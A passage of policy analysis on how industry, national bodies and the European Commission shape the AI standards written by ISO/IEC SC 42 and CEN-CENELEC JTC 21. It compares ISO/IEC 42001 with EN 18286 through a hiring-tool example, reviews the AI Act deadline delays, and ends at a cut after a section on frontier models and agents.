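SC 42's list of officers gives each person's national body but not their employer. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identifies some of the employers. It describes SC 42's chair as a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, so he apparently still worked for the company analysts had named in 2018. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft.

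An expert's employer matters even more in JTC 21, because the committee's standards can give companies legal protection under the AI Act. Experts reach both committees through their national bodies, so a company that wants influence starts with those bodies' mirror committees.

### How a company joins several delegations

INCITS, which runs the American mirror committee, admits fee-paying organisations based in the United States that have a material interest in the subject. Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends. In China, an employer nominates its expert and the authorities approve the appointment. Chinese rules also bar any single group, such as producers or users, from holding more than half of a national committee's seats.

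Every European country has its own national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a multinational can join the body of every country where it has a branch, pay each membership fee and then ask for a place in each national delegation. A small German software firm can do this only at DIN, the German body.

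The fee is a minor expense for a multinational, and it isn't always what keeps others out. A 2009 French decree exempts small firms, unions, approved consumer and environmental associations, and public universities from contributing to the cost of standards work. Yet only 4% of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French national body, comes from civil society. Time is probably the bigger obstacle, since someone has to pay an expert's salary through years of meetings.

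A few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members by affiliation. At AFNOR, the French body, industry has more than half the seats, including several people each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM, while academics and researchers have 18%. Of the British committee's 89 members, over half come from industry, about a fifth are academics, and two represent civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry, and the list includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

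Many of these members do very little. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If the same is true in Britain, one employee of a large company is barely 1% of the committee's members but could be a fifth of the people who write the standards.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their mirror committee agreed on, so their influence is more informal. Because they tend to know the files well, other members listen to them while the national position is still open. One JTC 21 expert said that a skilled delegate can also abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

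Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised JTC 21 for holding a plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024 and for letting Amazon sponsor another in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin was held at the University of Bath. Hosting a meeting probably wins a company some goodwill, but heading three delegations matters much more.

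### Counting 143 online profiles

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21" and recorded everyone who claimed to take part. It then added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from conference biographies and similar pages.

| Employer | People | Share |
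|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% for industry is the total for companies and consultancies. The others probably include public authorities and staff of standards bodies.

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Huawei was the only Chinese company in the sample. The study lists former employees separately: six from IBM, two each from Google and Huawei, and one from Microsoft. Some may still think like their old employer, but former employees are weaker evidence of a company's influence than current ones. Euronews (2025) did not make this distinction when it reported "at least three" representatives from Google.

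More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had only one person there. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, as many as the study found from civil society. The headcount supports the claim that industry is the largest group, but it doesn't show that a few American companies dominate. The evidence for their dominance comes from the mirror committees and the interviews.

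The sample is also incomplete. The Commission, which can see the list of registered members, put their number at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people in the sample were on the list, the sample would be missing 57 members. The industry share would then be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. So the study cannot show whether industry has a majority.

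Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the real numbers would differ but saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. There may be one, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21.

Several of the 143 worked, or had worked, on AI for NATO, national militaries, intelligence services or security contractors. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, could not recall a case in which a military agenda had been apparent.

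### Colleagues who speak for different countries

The study also draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One anonymous interviewee described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands together and voice very similar opinions, and then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier remembered an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another, when both worked for the same company. In JTC 21's meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country.

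Working groups proceed by consensus, and a convenor judges consensus partly by how widely people agree. Unless everyone knows that the seven speakers are colleagues, one company's opinion sounds like agreement among seven countries. The colleagues may not have coordinated, since people who work on the same products often reach the same conclusions, but the convenor would still need to know that they share an employer to judge how much their agreement means.

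Some of the experts are consultants, who do not have to say publicly whose interests they represent. Interviewees suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21. Ernst & Young had also assessed draft standards for the Commission in other fields, but the Commission said the firm would not assess the AI standards.

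Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, described how companies get to supply the first text. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its existing internal policy.

These claims rest on testimony, and most of the named sources work for groups that want stronger protection of rights. Nobody has published a count of how often colleagues speak for different countries. Hallensleben, who had less reason to exaggerate, confirmed some of it. He said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, but he did not say that they coordinated in secret.

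### A questionnaire with the opposite result

In its January 2025 answers, the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire about experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent, which JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025.

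The results are on an online platform that only members and a few officials can open. The Commission did not say how many people had responded or how many were in each category, and it told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on the subject.

The questionnaire and the LinkedIn study could both be right, because the result depends heavily on how the consultants are classified. If the study's 24 consultants count as independents, and so do the 29 people in its "others" category unless they belong to an authority, then 54 of the same 143 people are company employees and the remaining 89 form a majority of 62%. Putting all the consultants on either side would be wrong, because a self-employed engineer with a dozen small clients is more independent than a partner at Deloitte whose largest client makes AI systems.

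The two counts also covered different people. The questionnaire came from a group that works for wider participation, and experts who care about that may have been more likely to answer. Suppose JTC 21 has 110 industry experts and 90 others, and 40% of the industry experts respond but 60% of the others do. That gives 44 answers from industry and 54 from the others, who would make up 55% of respondents but only 45% of the committee. Some of the change may also be real, because the Commission had been paying for more experts from outside industry to take part.

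Neither count measures how much work the experts do. If 80 company experts spend eight hours a week on the standards and 120 others spend three, the companies supply 40% of the experts but 64% of the hours. CEN and CENELEC could publish a more useful table, without naming anyone, that shows how many meetings each type of employer's experts attended and how many of their comments the working groups accepted.

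### Should the users of a standard write it?

The Commission defends industry's role on two grounds. First, turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the technology works, and many of them work for companies. A standard written by people who had never built an AI system might require a test that nobody can perform. Second, companies are the main users of harmonised standards.

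Technical knowledge is a good reason to include company engineers in standards work. An engineer at a firm that sells hiring software knows how many applications a test needs before it can detect a given difference between men and women. But the engineer cannot work out from that knowledge how large a difference an employer may tolerate, which JTC 21 also has to address.

Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) sees some advantages in settling technical details outside the law, but thinks private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. Her objection would apply even to a committee with as many union members as engineers, since it would still be a private body. Galvagna (2023) similarly argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental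 rights.

The Commission responds that EU institutions keep control because lawmakers write the requirements and the Commission checks the finished standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after the Commission has listed the standard. These checks protect the public against a standard that clearly falls short of the law. They help less when the law allows several levels of protection, because the Commission then leaves the choice to the committee.

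Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every AI provider and much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a strong objection to a ban on conflicts of interest. It doesn't apply to Corporate Europe Observatory's more modest requests, such as publishing experts' affiliations and having consultants name their clients, because company employees could still help write the standards.

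### Money and posts for other interests

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms a right to representation in European standards work. The EU funds one organisation to represent each group. These organisations can join the discussions but cannot vote on a standard.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
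|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |

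Together these grants come to about €4.2 million a year and cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to machinery. ETUC's share would pay for only a handful of full-time staff. Giorgi said following the AI meetings and combining her members' comments is a full-time job in itself.

Small Business Standards holds the most important of the four posts. It leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the main ones for the AI Act. A convenor has to be neutral, but at least no large company leads that group. Small firms have their own interests, though. They may agree with consumer groups that a standard should be short and clear, and disagree with them over a bias test that costs a company of twelve people as much as it costs Microsoft.

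Others take part without this special status, including 5Rights (which works on children's rights online), Equinet (a network of national equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit. The Commission has paid for outside experts from universities, small firms and societal organisations. In early 2025 it said that civil society had clearly more experts in this work than in standards for other safety laws. Corporate Europe Observatory found that non-governmental organisations made up 9% of its JTC 21 sample, and it cites a 2004 study of the international body ISO in which they made up 3% of participants. The two methods differ, so this is only a rough sign of improvement.

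Small Business Standards and ETUC started the inclusiveness group in January 2023. Its active members include the Commission and a few industry representatives. The group meets monthly and produces a public newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. After the questionnaire, the group proposed measures to widen participation, but these too are on the closed platform.

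The Commission's evaluation of the 2012 regulation found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that long projects, travel and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back, especially in international work. An expert from another non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents. An organisation represented in JTC 21 does not automatically get a place in SC 42, whose texts JTC 21 may adopt. Dornier estimated that following both would take twice the resources.

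Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they do influence the working groups, where an argument can succeed without a vote. Dornier was waiting to see how much of that influence would remain after the national bodies voted. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called the European system ill-equipped for newer challenges such as AI's risks to consumers, and asked lawmakers to amend the 2012 regulation.

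### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission had not made the writing of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable enough. In May it had asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. The Commission answered that it did not have them. The Commission can open the list of members on the standards bodies' platform, but the list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. So the officials who monitor JTC 21 can't look up who an expert works for either.

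The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter asking about the Commission's reviews of draft standards, the transparency of the process and who takes part. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a harmonised standard has legal effects only after the Official Journal lists it. It argued that the Court's 2024 ruling on free access therefore did not cover them. It also said that it would have to refuse to release them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

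Part of the dispute was about how secret the committee is. Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. According to the fuller wording in the Commission's reply, this applies only when people use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and they can name someone who consents. That resembles the Chatham House rule, which many policy meetings use. Participants may still read the code more strictly. One non-profit expert believed the confidentiality rules prevented them from even discussing who was on the committee.

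Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work, but that important issues remained. The Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about how the Commission would handle requests for these documents, and whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

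The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for writing measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

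The Ombudsman's decision is a success for the Commission, since an independent office inspected its documents and accepted its account of the safeguards. The decision does not settle whether industry has too many seats, because the Ombudsman examines how EU institutions behave, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which can only encourage the standards bodies unless the law gives it more power. The revised standardisation law that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would reportedly require the standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part. To show whom the two dozen consultants in the LinkedIn sample work for, the list would also need to name their clients.

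## Has the contest made AI standards stricter or weaker?

Nobody knows what AI standards would look like if countries and companies had not competed over them. The closest thing to a test is comparing two standards for how an organisation manages its AI. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for worldwide use, and JTC 21 published EN 18286 in July 2026 to support the AI Act. Both are management system standards that had to pass expert consensus and ballots of national bodies. But only JTC 21 had to satisfy a law and had European Commission officials reading its drafts.

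### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own objectives

Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001. To do so, the organisation must adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess risks, decide how to treat them and review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where training data came from or planning how to tell users about incidents. The organisation decides which controls it needs, compares its choice with the list and gives reasons for any it leaves out. An outside auditor can check that all this is documented, that staff follow it and that the reasons make sense.

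ISO's general guidance on risk, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and ISO/IEC 42001 uses a shortened version. An effect can be good or bad, so an uncertain chance of winning customers is also a risk. The definition works for both a bank and a charity because each can use its own objectives. But the size of a risk then depends on those objectives, and harm to an outsider counts only if it affects one of them.

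SC 42 partly made up for this by also requiring an impact assessment, which covers the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and society. Organisations must take the results into account when they assess risks, but they remain free to decide how much harm is acceptable.

### EN 18286 and harm to other people

EN 18286 describes a quality management system for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. It is mainly for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

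CEN-CENELEC released the draft *prEN 18286* (2025) for comment in October 2025, and the published text may differ in places. The draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. It defines "quality" as meeting the legal requirements, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality standard, customers' expectations also count. Even a company's quality objectives have to serve compliance with the law, so it can't exclude a risk by choosing different objectives.

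| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty, judged against the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and justifies exclusions | The provider must meet every applicable legal requirement and prove it if it uses its own method |
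| Tests | The organisation defines its own criteria | The provider sets limits that others can verify and describes tests so that others can repeat them |
| Serious incidents | A plan for telling users | A report to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The organisation | The provider, within the law |

EN 18286 is clearly stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, though not in every clause, because an outsider can check more of it. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control requiring a channel for staff to report concerns about an AI system, although a company may leave it out if it justifies doing so. Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider "can" set up such a channel but does not have to. The draft also only recommends taking measures against environmental damage and consulting the people a system affects.

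### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications. The company wants the tool to halve the time recruiters spend on each vacancy and to please the employers who buy it, and the tool does both. But it was trained on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people. One employer receives applications from 600 people under 50 and 400 older people, all equally qualified. The tool shortlists 180 of the younger applicants (30%) and 48 of the older ones (12%). At the younger group's rate, it would have shortlisted 120 older applicants, so 72 missed out because of their age.

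Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company might estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing 500,000 euros, an expected loss of 10,000 euros. Retraining its AI tool would cost 50,000 euros, so the company should accept the risk if it considers only its commercial objectives.

The impact assessment should cover the 72 people, and an auditor could object if the company had never looked at age. But once the company has recorded the problem, it judges the problem against acceptance criteria it wrote itself. If those criteria allow the difference, the standard contains no figure that would let the auditor fail the company. A more careful company could make fairness one of its objectives, and the same standard would then push it to fix the tool.

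Under EN 18286, the 72 lost places count as harm whatever the company's goals, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination. The company has to turn that prohibition into a testable requirement, set a limit, and describe the test well enough for someone else to repeat it. Suppose it requires the shortlisting rate for older applicants to be at least 80% of the rate for younger ones, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used. The tool's ratio is only 40% (12 divided by 30), so it fails.

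The company chose the 80% itself, however, and a company that chose 35% would pass its own test. It would struggle to convince an authority that 35% gives the "high level of protection" the draft calls for, but because the standard sets no number, the argument would be about the law.

Asking older workers about the tool might have exposed the problem early. One example in the draft describes consulting workers and their representatives about recruitment systems as "essential", but the clause it illustrates only recommends that providers consider it. The duties are firmer if the discrimination is discovered after the tool is on sale. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, and the company must report them to the authorities within 15 days.

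Stricter wording does not guarantee stricter checking. The maker of the hiring tool may assess its own compliance with the AI Act, so no outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, has to let an auditor in. The looser standard may therefore get more outside scrutiny, at least until a market surveillance authority asks to see the provider's documents. (EU law already bans age discrimination in hiring, so the tool could be illegal whatever certificate its maker holds.)

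### Adopting ISO's text or writing a European one

JTC 21 could have avoided much of this work by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which came out sixteen months before the Commission's deadline for the AI Act standards.

Global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones, as JTC 21's former chair confirmed. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and Brazil could then run one management system and pay for one audit. Companies that had already prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 would have been ready on the first day. A firm that sells only in Europe had less to gain from a global text, though it too would have liked a standard sooner.

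The most important opponent was the European Commission. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, its AI Office said in May 2024 that the ISO text did not fully match the Act as adopted. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it had formally assessed the standard for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" between the ISO text and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. Another obstacle, Smith points out, is that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to pick from a list.

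Consumer groups also wanted firmer rules. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC pressed for clear requirements from the start and welcomed the finished standard for turning the law into processes that others can verify. JTC 21's minutes are not public, so it is hard to tell how many national bodies supported each side or whether some changed their minds after the Commission's ruling.

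Supporters of ISO texts won on some points. EN 18286 uses the framework of ISO/IEC 42001, including modified clauses on leadership, policy and objectives, and copies its clause on documenting corrective action word for word. It also has a table that shows companies with an ISO system where to find the matching clauses. For more technical subjects, such as how an AI system logs events and how to evaluate software that processes language, JTC 21 is still working from ISO and IEC texts. It wrote its own standards mainly where the Act's view of risk matters most.

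### What the Commission looked for in the drafts

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act. It found problems with their structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were. The Commission has not said publicly whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, but its checklist suggests that vagueness was the bigger concern.

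CEN and CENELEC had agreed the checklist with the Commission for use in all fields, and the Commission will use it again on the final texts. Several of its criteria concern strictness directly:

- The standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests should be reproducible and should show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements.
- Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, rather than the company's competence or resources.

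EN 18286 fits these criteria awkwardly. The draft requires the provider to write reproducible tests but doesn't contain any. It also devotes whole clauses to the provider's resources and the competence of its staff. The Commission accepted the standard anyway, probably because Article 17 regulates the provider and explicitly requires things like resource management and a division of responsibilities. No committee could have removed all the looseness in EN 18286, because part of it comes from the law.

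The same criteria should have more effect on the drafts about accuracy, robustness and data. If the Commission cites an accuracy standard that contains no test, the law will be much harder to blame for the omission.

### Fifteen months late

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| October 2024 | Members approve the project for EN 18286 |
| April 2025 | The Commission's original deadline passes |
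| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies and the public comment on the draft of EN 18286 |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| July 2026 | EN 18286 comes out; the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
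| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The project for EN 18286 started 17 months after the Commission's request, about six months before the deadline. Part of those 17 months went into finding out that ISO/IEC 42001 would not suffice. JTC 21 then needed 21 months, which is fast compared with the Commission's figure of six years for the European average.

The other drafts were further behind. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organisations' technical boards decided in mid-October 2025 that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for final comments. If a draft got a positive result in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The aim was to have the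 standards by the end of 2026.

If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments only in the next edition. The enquiry is the first chance for most outsiders to read a draft, so if a trade union finds a serious gap in one of these standards, the standard would be published with the gap still there. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Commission has also moved its own check forward and will assess these drafts before the enquiry begins. The Commission, unlike the public, can therefore still get the text changed before publication.

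EN 18286 took the normal route, with a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to a catalogue entry. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was the first standard written for the AI Act to be published. Under the draft standard's legal annex, citation gives a provider the presumption of conformity with most of Article 17. For the part on risk management, the provider also needs a risk management system that complies with Article 9, but prEN 18228, JTC 21's standard for such systems, was not ready.

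Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the drafts on risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness had not yet reached the enquiry stage in early 2026. The data standard was still in development in July. An enquiry takes twelve weeks, so any draft that entered it after about 8 October would not finish it by the end of the year. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and had no plans at the time to write common specifications itself.

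### Lawmakers move the deadline

The high-risk rules were originally due two or three years after the Act's adoption in 2024, as Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues explain in a brief for the Commission's research centre. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

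The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards as one of their reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities. They wrote that without standards, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The first standard came out within a week after the law was published.

The postponement matters more for the hiring tool than any clause in EN 18286, because the tool's maker can ignore the standard until December 2027 without breaking the AI Act. The postponement also creates a bad incentive. If late standards lead lawmakers to postpone a law, a company that dislikes the law has a reason to prolong the drafting, which it can do by raising plausible technical objections. There is no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 did this on purpose, and the late start and the number of subjects are enough to explain much of the delay. When the Commission proposed the new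 law in late 2025, the trade union confederation ETUC predicted in its newsletter that the postponement would have little effect on JTC 21's work.

### Why both standards leave the limit to the company

Neither text specifies how large a difference between age groups is acceptable for the hiring tool. Industry pressure could explain this, but so could the need for consensus, the lack of good measurements, or the management system format. These explanations lead to different predictions, so better records could distinguish between them.

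If industry pressure is the main cause, clauses should be weaker where they would cost the drafters' employers money, even when a good test exists. In the draft of EN 18286, the binding clauses mostly follow duties in the AI Act. The softer ones cover matters that Article 17 does not require: consulting workers, environmental damage and channels for staff concerns. Companies may have blocked everything beyond the legal minimum, or the drafters may have kept to what the Commission had ordered. Finding out would require the earlier drafts, the comments on them and the names of the commenters' employers. A series of company comments that turned "shall" into "should" would be strong evidence of pressure.

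**Consensus rules** should produce looser standards as more people have to agree, especially on subjects where national laws differ. JTC 21's emergency measures allow a test of this, because a small group is finishing six drafts that may never face a formal vote. If these turn out stricter than comparable standards that took the normal route, the need for wide agreement probably loosened the others. The test is far from perfect, because the small group also had less time, and its members' employers could matter more than its size.

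A lack of good tests is a reasonable explanation for weak standards on subjects such as human oversight, where engineers have no generally accepted way to check whether a person can control a system. If this is the main cause, standards should become stricter as tests improve, regardless of who sits on the committee. But a poor test doesn't always stop a standards body from setting a number. China set its 90% threshold for generative AI even though people can disagree about which answers are acceptable.

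Some apparent measurement problems are disagreements about fairness. Suppose that 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, and that 50 of the younger group and 30 of the older group are qualified. A tool that makes no mistakes shortlists 50 and 30, so the older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's, and the tool fails the 80% rule. To pass, it would have to shortlist ten unqualified older people or turn away thirteen qualified younger ones. One expert may want similar shortlisting rates, and another may want as few mistakes as possible. Better data will not resolve this disagreement, so the simplest way for a committee to finish its text is to let each company choose.

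The management system format would produce loose limits even with ideal experts and perfect tests. ISO 9001, which the contest over AI did not influence, also lets a factory set its own quality objectives. EN 18286 can be compared with prEN 18229-2, JTC 21's coming standard on accuracy and robustness, which concerns the AI system itself. If the same committee, working under the same rules and with similar companies taking part, puts limits and tests into prEN 18229-2, then the format was the main reason EN 18286 lacks them. If prEN 18229-2 also leaves everything to the provider, the format does not explain their absence.

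The published standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 share a format, and both committees had to reach consensus with the same imperfect measurements and many company experts involved. EN 18286 still defines risk more strictly, includes tests that others can repeat and sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The most likely reason is that the Commission requested it, backed by a law, and could reject the result. This evidence is limited, because there are only two standards and SC 42 had to write for countries with very different laws.

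There is little sign that rivalry between countries weakened ISO/IEC 42001. Its approach to risk goes back to ISO 31000, first published in 2009, and much of its structure comes from a template that ISO prescribes for all management system standards. Rivalry may even have indirectly made the European text stricter, since the EU wanted rules that reflect its own values and was willing to wait for them.

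### Could the looser standard do more good?

A standard helps only where companies use it. Imagine 1,000 companies whose AI systems all cause the same amount of harm. If 100 of them adopt a strict standard that prevents half of the harm, total harm falls by 5%. If 600 adopt a loose one that prevents a tenth, it falls by 6%. ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage in reach because a company in Kenya or Brazil can use it without reference to EU law, and so can a hospital that only buys AI. It also costs less to follow, and companies may take it more seriously than a demanding standard, where they might be tempted to do the paperwork and change nothing else.

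Environmental management offers some evidence that a loose management standard can change what companies do. ISO 14001 lets companies set their own environmental goals, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than the others. The result held after they accounted for the facilities' earlier emissions and for the possibility that cleaner ones were more likely to join.

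All of those facilities were major polluters under the US Clean Air Act, though, so they also faced binding limits and inspectors. The study is good evidence that a loose standard can add something to a strict law, but weaker evidence of what ISO/IEC 42001 will achieve in a country with no AI law, where a certificate may be the only check on the hiring tool.

A widely used certificate can also discourage stricter demands. An employer who sees that a hiring tool's maker has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not ask how many older applicants the tool rejects. Researchers could measure this by sending the same test applications to hiring tools from companies with the ISO certificate, companies that follow EN 18286 and companies that use neither. They would need to test the tools before and after each company adopted its standard, because companies that already treat applicants fairly may be the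 first to adopt one.

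## Are the rules for the most capable AI models written in these committees?

As of December 2026, these committees mostly do not write the rules for the most capable AI models. The European standards for the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and a system's use determines whether it is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but usually not one that writes and deploys software, however capable the model behind it.

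The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. No harmonised standard covers these duties.

### What the committees have started

SC 42 has several projects on generative AI, though they deal more with ordinary quality and risk than with extreme dangers. One is a draft amendment to add generative AI to the committee's vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). It had reached the enquiry stage, and the European bodies were considering the same text in parallel.

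Singapore has proposed a common method for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it should make results easier to reproduce and to compare between organisations and countries. SC 42 considered the proposal in April 2026 at a meeting in Singapore of more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on testing tools that Singapore's government had already developed. Companies that use those tools would therefore probably have little to change.

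Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26200, was to cover the evaluation of large language models, including their biases and security. Its scope excluded proprietary models, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude. Voting on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025. Seven weeks later, the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia listed it as a preliminary work item, so the vote had apparently not made it a full project.

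| Subject | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary for generative AI | Amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, enquiry stage in 2025 | Same text, in parallel |
| Risks of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 25568, committee draft in May 2026 | No known project |
| Testing of generative AI | ISO/IEC 42119-8, under discussion in April 2026 | No known project |
| Evaluation of large language models | ISO/IEC 26200, preliminary in January 2026 | Only a draft on language processing in general |
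| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No known project | No known project |
| Safeguards for frontier models | No known project | No known project |
| Incident reports by model developers | No known project | No known project (EN 18286 covers high-risk systems) |
| Agents | No known dedicated standard | Covered only as AI systems |

"Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. SC 42 may have early work on them that is not public.

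The European drafts have no separate category for agents. Nannini and colleagues say the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomously a system acts, and they expect the cybersecurity draft to deal with agents' use of outside tools. But security researchers published their main surveys of attacks on agents too late for the January 2026 drafts. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks agents pose.

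### Three years of drafting, a few months between models

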